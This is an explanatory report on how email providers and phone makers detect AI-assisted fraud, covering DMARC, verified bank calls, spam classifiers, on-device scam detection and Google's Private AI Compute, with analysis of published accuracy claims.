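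For bank scams, the protection of domains that scammers want to imitate matters more than the protection of the average domain. About 95% of Fortune 500 companies have DMARC records and more than 80% enforce them, according to EasyDMARC's release. An email that forges the exact address of one of those companies usually won't reach the inbox if the recipient's provider honours DMARC. Forging the address of a local solicitor or a small supplier is probably easier.

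### Checking a phone call

Scammers can fake the source of a phone call as well as an email, using an internet calling system to make a bank's number appear on the victim's screen. In May 2026, Google announced an Android feature called verified financial calls to counter this (Liderman, 2026, *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026*). It requires Android 11 or later, and the customer must be signed in to a participating bank's app. When a call appears to come from the bank, Android checks with the app whether the bank is really calling. If it isn't, the phone ends the call and shows a notification.

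Banks can also mark some numbers as inbound-only, meaning customers call them but the bank never calls from them. Android can end any incoming call showing such a number without further checks, since the call cannot be genuine.

This is a stronger test than DMARC in one way, because the bank's app can confirm a particular call while it is happening, whereas a DMARC pass shows that a message came through a sender the domain's owner had authorised in advance. A cloned voice therefore doesn't help the scammer. Sources differ on what happens when the app gets no clear answer. Liderman writes that the phone hangs up if the app confirms that there is no call, while Google's *Protect yourself from likely scam calls* says it hangs up if the bank cannot confirm that the call is genuine. Under the second rule, a fault at the bank could cut off its real calls.

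Google began with Revolut, a British financial company, and the Brazilian banks Itaú and Nubank. *La nueva función de Android que detecta llamadas falsas de tu banco* (Qué!, 2026) reported in June that the feature was already working in Spain. *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that by October Google was also working with Banco do Brasil. Google's help page does not list the banks or countries. It directs customers to their phone's settings, where the relevant page appears only if they have a participating app.

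Brazil has a particular need for checks on who is calling. Scams in which a caller poses as a bank's call centre rose 195.7% there in twelve months, according to the Brazilian banks' federation (Jornal 24 Horas, 2026, *Android faz parceria com bancos e lança alerta de falsas ligações bancárias*). Banco do Brasil has over 80 million customers, who call it on 4004-0001, a number it never uses for outgoing calls. Google began blocking incoming calls that showed this number on Android phones, and stopped more than 77,000 in the first week, the bank told the news agency Agência Brasil (Máximo, 2026, *BB e Google bloqueiam mais de 77 mil chamadas fraudulentas*).

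That count is good evidence that scammers were forging the number on a large scale and that the phone's maker could stop them. But it covers only one week, and scammers can change the number they display. It also does not show how many of those calls would have led to a loss.

The bank does call customers from another number, 4003-3001. Since September it has attached a digital signature to those calls, which the telephone company verifies before connecting them, much as a mail server verifies DKIM. The customer's phone can then show that the call is from the bank. In tests, customers answered about 30% more of the calls labeled this way.

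Google has since applied the same idea to calls from friends and relatives. If a call appears to come from a saved contact, the recipient's phone can check with the contact's phone and, if that phone is not making a call, warn the recipient to hang up. Both people need Android 12 or later and Google's phone, messaging and contacts apps, according to the identity-verification company Shufti.

All of these checks begin with the number on the screen. If a scammer calls from an ordinary mobile number and says, "I'm calling from your bank's fraud department", Android has no bank number to verify. The customer has to notice that the number is unfamiliar, and banks sometimes call from unfamiliar numbers.

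### Three scams that pass every check

A message that passes DMARC comes from someone who could send mail for the domain in the From line, but the check doesn't establish who that person is or what they want. Cloudflare found that 89% of the messages it processed in the first quarter of 2026 passed, according to DMARCguard, so a pass alone is weak evidence that a message is legitimate. Gmail treats authentication as one of several signals, along with the domain's reputation and users' spam reports, according to Kumaran's *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*.

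The easiest way round the check is a lookalike domain. A scammer can register bank-alerts.example, publish correct SPF and DKIM records for it, and even set its DMARC policy to "reject". Messages from the domain pass the check because the scammer really does own it. The reader may never look at the address, since many mail apps show mainly the display name. The sender can set that name to "Your Bank", and DMARC does not cover it. Google's *Email sender guidelines* forbid deceptive display names and require internationalised domains to follow a Unicode standard that limits confusing mixtures of alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "а" among Latin letters. That standard does not stop bank-alerts.example, which uses ordinary letters.

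Authentication still helps a little here, because the scammer must send under a name that a provider can track. Gmail records volume and complaints for each domain, and a new domain that suddenly sends thousands of emails will attract attention. But a careful scammer doesn't need to send that many. Heiding and colleagues sent their phishing emails ten at a time, and no provider blocked the AI-written ones. At that volume the bulk-sender rules do not apply, and the domain gets too few complaints to earn a bad reputation. The scammer can also drop the domain after a few days and buy another.

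A hacked account is harder to get but much more useful. Suppose a scammer steals the password of a clerk at a building firm and emails a customer that the firm's bank details have changed. The firm's real mail server sends the message with a valid signature, so it correctly passes all three checks, and a "reject" policy doesn't stop it.

The sender's history now helps the scammer. According to Google's guidelines, Gmail is less likely to treat an email as spam if the recipient has saved the sender as a contact, and a regular customer may well have saved the clerk's address. The scammer can also read old invoices and conversations and use a language model to copy the clerk's style. The firm's email provider may notice a login to the clerk's account from an unusual place, but the recipient's provider normally cannot see that evidence.

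Finally, the scammer can have an honest company send the email. Many services for signing documents, sharing files, sending invoices or running mailing lists send messages on their customers' behalf. The scammer opens an account, uploads a document that tells the reader to call a "refund department", and enters the victim's email address. The service then sends its usual notification from its own domain, with a valid signature and a link to its own website. A recipient who checks the address and the link will find that both are genuine.

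Google holds services that email documents for their clients responsible for what those clients send, and tells them to immediately remove any client who sends spam. Complaints about one client can damage the reputation that the others share, which gives Google some leverage, but this leverage is weak for a large service. If a service sends a million emails a day to Gmail users and 500 are scams, then even if every recipient reported them, its spam rate would be 0.05%, half the level that Google asks senders to stay under. Gmail could hardly block the service's whole domain, because that would also stop other clients' contracts and invoices. To catch these scams, somebody has to check the document or the account that uploaded it.

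## Classifying what an email says

To stop scams that pass every authentication check, a provider has to use other evidence, such as the sender's record and the email's wording, links and attachments. It combines this evidence into a score and acts on that score.

### One email through the filter

*Step-by-step threat protection in Microsoft Defender for Office 365* describes the filter Microsoft sells to organisations. A scammer might, for example, email an office worker to say that their mailbox is full, with a link to a copy of the company's login page.

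Microsoft first checks the connection, refusing mail from internet addresses and domains with a known bad record and slowing down any address that sends many messages in a short time. A scammer with a rented server and a week-old domain has no bad record yet. Microsoft concedes that these checks stop less than they used to because attackers now get round them fairly easily.

Next, Microsoft checks the sender. Besides authentication, it uses a record of whom each employee normally corresponds with, which can expose a stranger posing as a regular contact. It also looks for imitations of the employer's addresses, such as one with a Greek "α" instead of an "a". An email signed "IT Support" from an unrelated domain may trigger neither check.

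Microsoft then examines the content. Some machine-learning models look for phishing in the headers, wording and links together, while others use the structure of the text and the frequency of particular words. Microsoft also compares links with lists of known malicious addresses. If a message already looks suspicious, Microsoft opens its link in a sandbox, an isolated computer where a malicious page or file can do no damage. It also opens attachments this way. Microsoft can hold back a whole campaign until it has tested a suspicious file.

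Links deserve this attention because a provider usually still has a web address to test, even when AI varies the wording of every email. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.9 million distinct phishing emails that the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry coalition, collected between June 2025 and June 2026. The study used GPT-5.1 to sort the emails by theme and by what the scammer wanted the reader to do, after checking its answers against 1,000 emails that two people had labelled by hand. In 73% of the emails the scammer wanted the reader to follow a link, while no theme accounted for more than 21.3%.

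Fake invoices increasingly avoid links. Park and colleagues compared their emails with an older public collection and found that the share of invoice scams asking the reader to get in touch offline, for example by phone, rose from 6.7% in 2015 to 46.9% in 2025. The scammer often puts the invoice in a PDF and writes only a short email, so a filter has little email text to examine and no link to open. The provider can still extract the PDF's text and check whether the same phone number has appeared in other scams.

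Microsoft gives each message a spam confidence level. A level of 5 or 6 means spam and 7 to 9 means high-confidence spam, according to Microsoft's documentation. By default, both go to the junk folder. Microsoft's *Spam confidence level (SCL) in EOP* describes a strict setting that sends both to quarantine, outside the employee's mailbox. Organisations therefore have some control over how strictly the filter treats spam, but Microsoft always quarantines messages it is confident are phishing, and employees cannot release them.

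Gmail can reject a message, file it as spam, or deliver it with a red or yellow warning banner. *How we're helping you avoid scams this tax season* (Liderman, 2026) calls the banner the reader's first line of defence against phishing.

Providers can still act on an email after delivering it. Microsoft rewrites links so that each click goes through its servers, which check the address again, and it can remove a message from mailboxes after learning that it is malicious. The "mailbox full" email might arrive at nine o'clock and disappear at ten, which helps only if the employee hasn't typed in a password by then.

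### Where the training labels come from

A classifier learns from examples labelled as spam or legitimate, and users provide many of these labels. Gmail's filters learn when a user marks an email as spam or shows that they want a sender's mail in their inbox, according to Kumaran. Microsoft uses feedback from Outlook.com, its consumer email service, to improve the filter it provides to organisations.

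These labels are imperfect because people report newsletters they signed up for but no longer want. More seriously, a person who believes a scam has no reason to report it, so the most convincing scams produce the fewest labels.

Providers also receive more reports than their staff can examine. In 2024 Google trained a large language model on phishing, malware and spam, and used it to review 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day, according to *Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024). In November 2025 Microsoft introduced what it calls an agentic grading system, which it says reduces the need for people to review the emails that customers submit (Microsoft, 2026). Faster review lets providers block a scam for other users sooner after the first victim reports it, but it doesn't help with scams that nobody reports.

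### Reading disguised words

Spammers have long hidden words from filters by misspelling them, swapping in lookalike letters from other alphabets or inserting invisible characters. Google's main published defence against these tricks is RETVec (Resilient and Efficient Text Vectorizer).

A neural network works on numbers, so a program first has to convert an email's words into numbers. Google's earlier spam model used a converter called SentencePiece, which has a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments. It might have an entry for "password" but none for "passw0rd", with a zero, which it would break into unfamiliar pieces. The classifier could then miss that the email is about a password.

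*RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a converter that turns words into numbers without a vocabulary. It takes up to 16 characters of each word and writes each character's Unicode number as 24 binary digits, so a word becomes 384 zeros and ones. A small neural network with about 230,000 parameters then compresses these into 256 numbers, which go to the spam classifier.

The researchers trained the small network on words from 157 languages. They made 20 copies of each word and put random typos in 16 of them by deleting, inserting, substituting or swapping characters. They trained the network to give copies of the same word similar numbers and different words dissimilar ones, so "passw0rd" should end up close to "password" even if nobody has listed that misspelling.

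To test this on email, Bursztein and colleagues replaced SentencePiece with RETVec in a version of a model from Google's spam filter, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. At a threshold where the model wrongly flags 0.80% of honest mail, the new version caught 38% of the spam that the old one missed.

Google (2023) announced this as a 38% improvement in the spam detection rate, but the share of spam caught rose by only about 0.51 percentage points. The two figures imply that the old model missed about 1.3% of spam and the new one about 0.8%. Google also reported 19.4% fewer false positives and an 83% cut in the model's use of Google's AI chips, which matters because the filter handles billions of messages.

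Deliberate disguise can still fool a classifier that uses RETVec. Bursztein and colleagues tested this on 1,000 news articles, rather than emails, with three programs that alter characters to fool a classifier. The attacks succeeded 71.3% of the time against a classifier using SentencePiece and 44.8% of the time against one using RETVec. A more basic limit for AI-enabled fraud is that a scammer can have a language model write a plausible, correctly spelt email, which has no disguised words for RETVec to uncover.

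### Language models as filters

To catch a well-written scam from its text, a filter has to work out what the sender wants the reader to do. Language models can do this to some extent. *LLM-Powered Intent-Based Categorization of Phishing Emails* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2025) tested whether four models could tell if an email was malicious from its subject line and body. Out of 100 emails, GPT-4o-mini was right on 97, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 96 and Phi-4 on 90. Qwen, the smallest and oldest model, was right on only 44, and in some tests it failed to answer in the required format. Newer models should do better.

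However, the honest emails came from the archive of the energy company Enron and the phishing emails from two other public collections, so the models may partly have been detecting which collection an email came from rather than whether it was phishing. The test was also far too small to show whether a mailbox provider could rely on such a model. To show with 95% confidence that a filter wrongly flags fewer than 0.001% of honest emails, a tester would need to run about 300,000 honest emails through it without a mistake.

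Google has that much mail, but its published results are hard to interpret. Wen writes that the new language model "alone blocks 20% more spam than before". Gmail could not block another 20% of all spam if it was already blocking 99.9%, so the comparison must be with something narrower, perhaps an earlier model doing the same job.

Wen also says users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. This is a more relevant measure because it counts scams that got through. But Wen credits all the security features Gmail launched that year, including the language model, and the number of reports also depends on how many scams people received and noticed. Google had added another model just before Black Friday. When Gmail flags a risky message, this model weighs hundreds of signals and chooses which protections to apply.

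Microsoft first applied language models to business email compromise, where there is often no link to test and the wording may be the best evidence. In late 2024 it said that these models alone blocked 140,000 such emails a day. Microsoft then announced that it was extending the approach to phishing in general (Cohen, 2025, *Microsoft Defender for Office 365's Language AI for Phish*). Its documentation now describes a system that sorts threats by type using large and small language models and older machine-learning methods.

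Microsoft also claimed 99.995% accuracy at detecting attackers' intent. Accuracy is a poor measure for rare events. If one email in 20,000 were a business email compromise, a program that labeled every email harmless would be 99.995% accurate but would miss every attack.

Cloudflare, which sells email security to organisations, has been more open about its design. According to Cloudflare's *From reactive to proactive* (2026), language models tag millions of unwanted emails a day with categories such as "PrizeNotification" or "SalesOutreach". Analysts learned from the tags that malicious emails posing as ordinary sales pitches were a persistent problem. Cloudflare used the tags to collect examples, including borderline ones that its older systems had struggled with, and trained a smaller model on them that is faster and cheaper to run. That model learned how senders phrase requests, create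 urgency and sound credible. It scores incoming mail for resemblance to this one kind of scam, and Cloudflare combines the score with the sender's reputation, the behaviour of the links and historical data before deciding whether to block the email.

In the third quarter of 2025, customers reported an average of 965 of these emails a day that Cloudflare had wrongly passed as clean. The average fell about 20% to 769 in the fourth quarter, and Cloudflare says daily reports have since fallen by two-thirds. A fall that continues over two quarters is reasonable evidence that the model helped, though scammers may simply have sent fewer of these emails. Cloudflare did not publish how many honest sales emails the model stopped, which is the figure most needed here because the scam emails resemble them.

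Google also relies on evidence from outside the email. Laurie Richardson, head of its Trust & Safety division, says in *Gmail bloquea 100 millones de intentos de phishing diarios* (Ramírez, 2026) that an important part of the work is finding signals that can be shared between products. A company that runs advertising, an app store, a browser and an email service can use what it learns about a scammer in one of them to protect the others, which gives it an advantage over a company that only filters email.

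### How many mistakes a good filter makes

Kumaran wrote in 2023 that Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware and blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day. If those 15 billion are 99.9% of all unwanted emails, about 15 million still reach inboxes every day. That is about one every five or six months for each of the 2.5 billion users Google reported in 2024.

The number of honest emails that Gmail blocks by mistake depends on how much honest mail it receives, which Google doesn't publish. Millman's early report of the 99.9% claim, *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning*, quoted Wen as saying that 50 to 70% of the messages Gmail received were spam. If the share were 60%, Gmail would receive 10 billion honest emails alongside the 15 billion unwanted ones.

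The table shows roughly what happens when the threshold moves, assuming that the scores of honest and unwanted mail each follow a bell curve of the same width, and that a middle threshold blocks 0.01% of honest mail and lets through 0.1% of unwanted mail. The rest of the table is calculated from those assumptions. Gmail's real scores will not fit the curves so neatly.

| Threshold for blocking | Honest emails blocked per day | Unwanted emails let through per day |
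|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 million (0.1%) | 1.5 million (0.01%) |
| Middle | 1 million (0.01%) | 15 million (0.1%) |
| High | 100,000 (0.001%) | 82 million (0.55%) |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle stops another 67 million unwanted emails but also 900,000 legitimate ones, or about 74 unwanted emails for each legitimate one. Lowering it from middle to low stops only 13.5 million more unwanted emails and another 9 million legitimate ones, or 1.5 for each. Few people would accept that second trade-off if the extra unwanted emails were advertisements for pills, but some might if they were all scams.

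The trade-off between catching scams and wrongly flagging honest mail gets worse for rare scams that closely resemble ordinary mail. Suppose scammers send Gmail users 100,000 carefully targeted emails a day, and a classifier catches all of them while wrongly flagging only 0.01% of honest mail. It would still flag a million honest emails a day, ten for every scam. Blocking everything it flags would be unreasonable, even though the classifier is very good.

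A warning harms honest senders less than a block does, so a provider can set a lower threshold for it. *Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced Protection users* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google did this in its browser in October 2026. People who have turned on Chrome's stronger protection still see a full-page red warning on sites that Google is confident are dangerous, and they now see a milder one on sites that only resemble known scams. Google said this let it show more warnings, but it did not publish either threshold or say how many honest sites it expects to flag. Gmail's yellow and red banners offer a similar compromise, but readers who often see banners on honest mail may learn to ignore them.

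### What the 99.9% is a percentage of

Google has quoted a 99.9% block rate for Gmail for years, but the categories it covers have changed. Kumaran applied it to spam, phishing and malware together. *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (Google, September 2025) applied it to "phishing and malware attempts", and Liderman applied it to spam and malware in March 2026. These are different claims, because phishing is a small share of the unwanted email Gmail blocks. Gmail blocks over 100 million phishing attempts a day, according to Ramírez, which is less than 1% of the 15 billion total.

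A filter could therefore stop 99.9% of all unwanted mail and still be much worse at stopping phishing. In the extreme case, if all 15 million missed emails were phishing, Gmail would catch about 87% of phishing (100 million out of 115 million). Google's 2025 wording rules this out if it means that Gmail stops 99.9% of phishing specifically. Even then, if 100,000 of the phishing emails each day were targeted, Gmail could miss all of them and still stop 99.9% of phishing.

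It is also unclear how Google counts the spam it fails to recognise. To know exactly what share of spam it blocks, Google would have to know about every spam email that got through. It can learn of some from user reports and later checks, but a scam that nobody identifies will count as legitimate mail.

In an older announcement, Google said that its machine-learning models, together with its other protections, were helping to block more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. It also said that new models built with its TensorFlow software were blocking about 100 million additional spam messages a day. If those messages had previously reached inboxes while Gmail was already stopping 99.9% of unwanted email, Gmail must have been receiving at least 100 billion unwanted emails a day, several times the 2023 figure. More likely, the 99.9% figure left out much of the spam that Google had not yet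 learned to recognise.

Microsoft's miss rate for malicious email is 0.003%, and it wrongly blocks 0.001% of clean email, according to Redmondmag's *New Email Security Transparency Dashboard for Office 365 Defender* (2025). The miss rate has a similar problem, because it could mean the share of malicious emails that get through or the share of all emails that are both malicious and missed. If an organisation receives 100 million emails, of which one million are malicious, 30 malicious emails get through under the first reading and 3,000 under the second.

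### Comparing filters

Microsoft has published comparisons between Defender and its competitors every quarter since July 2025, using real mail rather than staged attacks. Some of its customers use another company's gateway, which filters mail before Defender does. Microsoft counts the serious threats each arrangement misses per 1,000 users. Between February and April 2026, Defender missed 59% fewer than the best competing gateway.

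Microsoft's definition of a miss has changed. In the first report, Microsoft counted a threat as missed by a gateway only if the gateway neither stopped it before delivery nor removed it shortly afterwards, and applied a stricter rule to Defender. By June 2026, any threat that a gateway failed to detect before delivery counted as a miss. The new definition is stricter for competitors, but Microsoft says the gap was about the same in all four reports, so the change probably doesn't explain Defender's lead.

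The larger problem is that the count relies on threats observed in Microsoft's own systems, so it would probably omit a scam that neither Defender nor the gateway recognised. Organisations that pay for a second filter may also attract more attacks than those that don't, and dividing by the number of users doesn't correct for that.

Microsoft also compared products that move messages after Defender has delivered them. In the latest quarter, these products added 0.13% to the malicious mail caught and 0.28% to the spam, but 16.85% to the promotional mail. This suggests that a second filter mostly catches more promotional mail.

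Check Point, one of the companies in this group, objects in *Prevention Before the Inbox* that its product is meant to stop threats before delivery, so its low count of messages moved afterwards reflects its design and not a weakness. Check Point has sales to protect, but the argument is sound, because a count of messages moved after delivery leaves out the threats a product blocked beforehand.

Microsoft asked SE Labs, which tests security products, to review its method. SE Labs founder Simon Edwards supported using real mail because it covers everything that products face day to day. He added that staged tests can target specific, advanced or new techniques. For targeted AI-written fraud, staged tests matter most, because such fraud is too rare to affect an average over ordinary mail.

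Heiding and colleagues came close to testing how email providers' filters sort newly written scams, but they did not see which folder each email reached. A tester could find out by opening accounts with Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, sending each a mix of newly written scams and legitimate messages, and recording where every email landed. New accounts would lack the contact history that filters use, so the tester would first have to use them for ordinary correspondence for a while.

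## Scam detection in the phone's operating system

Email filters mostly act before anyone opens a message. This works well against a fake parcel notice, where the first message contains nearly the whole scam, but less well against a fake recruiter who opens with a friendly greeting and asks for money three weeks later. *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*, published in March 2025, explains that Google built scam detection into phones because ordinary spam protection acts before a conversation starts, while many scams turn harmful only partway through one.

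The victim's phone carries the call, displays the texts, opens the link, installs the app and runs the banking app, so its maker can watch for signs of a scam as they build up and interrupt when the victim is about to do something dangerous. An email provider can do neither once the scammer has persuaded the victim to ring a number.

### Following a conversation

Google puts some of its protections in Android itself and others in its Phone and Messages apps. Scam Detection in Google Messages examines texts from people who are not in the user's contacts. If it finds a suspicious pattern, it shows a warning of a likely scam in the conversation, and the user can dismiss the warning or report and block the sender. The classifier runs on the phone (on-device detection), so the content does not go to a server. But if the user reports a conversation, Google and the phone company receive the sender's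 details and recent messages.

The feature is on by default and now works in more than 20 countries. It first looked for parcel and job scams, and Google later added others, including scams involving unpaid road tolls, cryptocurrency, gift cards and fake technical support (Kleidermacher, 2025, *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2025*). On the newest Pixel and Samsung phones in the US, Canada and the UK, a small version of Google's Gemini language model does the analysis on the phone itself. According to Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*, this model is better at spotting romance scams that lead to fake investments, where the scammer builds trust slowly and no single message looks alarming.

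Scam Detection for calls is a separate feature that is off by default. When it is on, the phone analyses the speech in calls that might be scams, but never in calls with saved contacts. If a caller asks for gift cards to release a delivery, for example, the phone sounds an alert, vibrates and offers a button to end the call. It doesn't store audio or transcripts or send them to Google. Recent Pixels use Gemini Nano, the on-device Gemini model, and older ones use simpler models. The phone also beeps at the start of the call and every few minutes after that, so that the other person, including a scammer, knows the feature is running, according to Google's *Use Scam Detection*.

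Google's example of a success is an IT worker in California who got a call that seemed to come from his bank. The number looked right, and the caller knew his name and address and described a suspicious charge. The warning made him hang up and check his banking app, which showed no such charge. This is a single case chosen by Google, but it shows how a warning can help someone who knows how these scams work and is still half persuaded by one.

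Few people have this protection. It is available on Pixels in twelve countries and, in the US, on Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones. Google says that Scam Detection helps "millions of users", while Android runs on billions of devices. Google says it left the call feature off by default because phone conversations are not normally saved, whereas texts are already stored on the phone. That is a reasonable distinction, but the people who look for such a setting are probably not the ones most likely to be deceived.

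Android checks notifications from other companies' chat apps for scams, but not the conversations. It labels suspicious notifications "likely scam", and tapping the label shows advice such as not to share personal information. Only Pixel phones had this feature until October 2026, when Google announced that it would extend it to other manufacturers' phones. *Your Android phone is getting these 4 new anti-scam features* (Simons, 2026) lists eight of these manufacturers, including Xiaomi, OPPO and Motorola but not Samsung, the largest Android manufacturer.

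### Why the phone warns and does not hang up

Google says Scam Detection is "not 100% accurate" but gives no error rates, so the figures here are invented. Suppose 1 call in 1,000 is a scam, and a detector catches 95% of scams and wrongly flags 1% of honest calls. Out of 100,000 calls, it would flag 95 of the 100 scams and 999 of the 99,900 honest calls. About 9% of its 1,094 warnings would be right.

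If the phone hung up on every flagged call, it would cut off more than ten honest callers for each scammer, including some hospitals and schools. A mistaken warning does much less harm, as with email, and the person answering has information that the detector lacks, such as whether they have applied for a loan or are expecting a call from a builder.

If p is the share of calls that are scams, d the share of scams the detector catches and f the share of honest calls it wrongly flags, the share of warnings that are correct is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f). Raising d hardly helps because it is already close to 1. Reducing f helps a great deal, as does raising p by analysing only the calls most likely to be scams. The table keeps d at 95%.

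| Scams among the calls analysed | Honest calls wrongly flagged | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 49% |
| 1 in 50 | 1% | 66% |
| 1 in 50 | 0.1% | 95% |

Google raises p by not analyzing calls from saved contacts or calls that don't look like possible scams. As a result, a scammer who takes over a friend's phone number escapes the analysis. For texts, Google partly addresses this with Key Verifier, which lets two people confirm each other's encryption keys, for example by scanning a code. If someone later moves the friend's number to another phone, the contact no longer shows as verified.

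The detector also has to judge a call while it is still going on. After twenty seconds the caller may have said only that there is a problem with an account, which is what a real bank would say. By the time the caller mentions gift cards, the evidence is strong, but the victim may have already given away a password. Waiting for more evidence therefore makes the detector more accurate but less able to prevent harm.

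### Sending the conversation to Google's cloud

A model that fits on a phone is much smaller than the ones Google runs in its data centres, and many phones cannot run even the small one. On 23 October 2026, Google began rolling out an opt-in setting for its Messages app called Enhanced Protection, alongside the existing Standard Protection, according to Li (2026), in *Google Messages rolling out Enhanced Protection mode against spam and scams*. The new setting uses the larger Gemini models in Google's cloud to assess the context of conversations with unknown senders and try to work out what the sender wants.

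This gives up the main privacy advantage of on-device detection, because message content now leaves the phone. Google's answer is a system called Private AI Compute. Pogorelec reports that Google says the system keeps the data inaccessible to everyone else, including Google. Google hired the security company NCC Group to review the system in 2025, and ten consultants spent 100 working days on it. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system works.

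The phone encrypts its request using a public key that comes with its software. Google keeps the matching secret key in a separate service, which decrypts the request only for a server with a valid token. The token comes from Borg Prime, the system that coordinates all the tasks on Google's network. Before issuing one, Borg Prime performs a check called remote attestation, in which it examines a report, signed with the help of the server's processor, on exactly which software the server is running.

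The server handles the request inside an enclave, an isolated area whose memory even the machine's administrator cannot read. It passes the request through further enclaves to Google's AI chips, which run the model, and the answer returns to the phone. The servers hold the user's data only in working memory and for as short a time as possible. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that relays run by other companies hide the phone's internet address, so that an intruder on one server would struggle to pick out a particular person's messages.

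NCC Group found that an attacker might, under certain conditions, use the timing of traffic through a relay to identify a user. It rated the flaw hard to exploit, and Google replied that the traffic of many simultaneous users hides any one of them. The more important limit is that the design requires the AI chips to work on decrypted text, because methods for computing on encrypted data are far too slow for a language model. Google builds those chips and runs Borg Prime. Anderson and colleagues conclude that a rogue employee could not access the data but that Google "as a whole organization" could, for instance by having Borg Prime approve an altered server that copied every message. They think that any provider would have this power and that Google has taken every commercially reasonable precaution.

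So Google's claim holds against its own staff acting alone, but not against the company acting deliberately or under compulsion. Google publishes digital fingerprints of the server software and has promised to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence, which would make a change harder to hide. The review did not cover the phone apps that use the system, and it finished a year before Enhanced Protection appeared.

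Enhanced Protection also checks links on the phone. Google Messages already blocked known malicious addresses, but a scammer's new domain isn't on any list yet. Gemini Nano now combines its own assessment with current information from the web, so it can flag sites nobody has catalogued. This requires a recent phone, such as a Pixel 10 or later, a Galaxy S26 or one of Samsung's newest folding phones. Users of the setting also get a fuller warning, with more time to think, before they open any link from a number outside their contacts.

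### Interrupting the dangerous step

Other protections detect actions that scammers commonly ask for, without analyzing the conversation. In a typical case, a caller claiming to be from the bank offers to help with a problem and asks the victim to share their phone screen. The caller can then read passwords as the victim types them, or guide the victim through a transfer.

Android can hide login fields and payment screens while someone is sharing the screen. This began with ordinary apps, and in October 2026 Google began extending it to web pages in Chrome and other apps, on phones with Android 15 or later. When the call ends, the phone also prompts the user to stop sharing. During a call with someone outside the user's contacts, Android blocks several risky steps. According to Techgoondu's *Google enhances Android anti-scam protections starting in Singapore* (2024), the user cannot turn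 off Play Protect, the built-in scanner for malicious apps that scammers have often tricked victims into disabling. On Android 16, the user also cannot install an app from outside the official store for the first time, or grant an app accessibility permissions that would let it control the phone. These blocks inconvenience honest users only slightly, unlike a cut-off call, because they can take the same steps after hanging up.

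Scammers also exploit call forwarding by persuading victims to type a short code on the phone's keypad that sends their calls to the scammer. The scammer can then answer when the bank calls with a one-time passcode. From early December 2026, Pixels and some other phones display a warning before a forwarding code takes effect, and Android stops apps from turning on forwarding in the background.

In 2025, Google started a UK pilot for banking apps with Monzo, NatWest and Revolut. If a customer opens the bank's app while sharing their screen and talking to someone outside their contacts, the phone displays a warning with one button that ends the call and stops the sharing. The customer has to wait 30 seconds before carrying on. Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps* says the pause helps break the "spell" that the scammer creates through urgency. The pause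 also gives the victim time to notice that a bank would not need to see the screen.

This warning should rarely be wrong because its conditions are so narrow. Few honest callers who aren't in the customer's contacts need to watch the customer use a banking app. In the terms of the table above, p is high before any classifier analyzes the conversation, so using AI to improve the script or clone a voice does not help a scammer avoid the warning.

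Google reports that the pilot helped "thousands of users" end calls that could have cost them a lot of money. It has since extended the warning to most major UK banks and started pilots in Brazil, India and the United States, where JPMorganChase and Cash App take part. But Google did not report how many users saw the warning and carried on, how many of the calls were scams, or whether the customers who hung up lost less in the following weeks than similar customers who never saw the warning. Later losses matter because a scammer can ring back and say that the bank's warning is a known fault.

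The warning also requires a call and a shared screen, and an investment scammer who has spent weeks in a chat group needs neither. Google's checks on calls that display a bank's number address a different weakness, and they too do nothing to stop a transfer the victim has already decided to make.

### Stopping a malicious app

Some scammers want the victim to install an app that can read text messages and take control of the phone, so that the scammers can move the money themselves. Google Play Protect's "enhanced fraud protection" blocks an installation outright if the app comes from a browser, a messaging app or a similar source and asks for a sensitive permission, such as reading texts.

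Google first tried blocking installations this way in Singapore in February 2024, with the government's Cyber Security Agency, and has since extended it to 185 markets and 2.8 billion devices. Google says it blocked 266 million installation attempts involving 872,000 different apps in 2025. The number of people affected is smaller because one person can make several attempts. In Singapore, 2.49 million blocked attempts up to June 2025 came from 550,000 devices, or between four and five per device, according to Tan (2025), *Opening Address by SMS Tan Kiat How at the Mobile Security Roundtable*. Google's total also doesn't separate malicious apps from legitimate ones blocked because of a permission they requested.

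Singapore's crime figures come from the government rather than Google, and they measure harm. Reported malware scams fell from 1,899 in all of 2023 to 95 in the first half of 2024, according to a Straits Times article on Magzter. Google's block began in that half-year, but banks and the authorities had also introduced new measures, so the fall is evidence for their combined effect.

The improvement partly reversed in the first half of 2025, when malware scams rose 266% from a year earlier, Tan reported. Scammers had begun to misuse Android Debug Bridge, a developer tool for testing apps, to control victims' phones remotely, he said. A 266% rise from 95 cases would be about 350, well below the roughly 950 per half-year in 2023. Losses from malware scams fell over 2025 as a whole, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*. On these figures, the combined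 defences made malware scams much rarer but did not end them.

Malware is also a small part of the problem. In most of Singapore's scam cases, the victims make the transfers themselves, which blocking a malicious app does not prevent. The rule also does not cover apps from Google's own store. Google kept 1.75 million apps that broke its policies out of the store in 2025, but fake investment apps still get into official stores.

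### Apple and Microsoft

Apple has relied more on screening unknown callers and senders. iOS 26, released in September 2025, added an option for the iPhone to answer calls from unknown numbers, ask for the caller's name and reason for calling, and show the reply on the screen so that the owner can decide whether to pick up. Apple's Messages app can also move texts from unknown senders to a separate list, where they stay silent until the owner accepts them. Google's Call Screen similarly answers unknown callers on some phones, and Google has tested an option in Singapore to block all texts from unknown international numbers.

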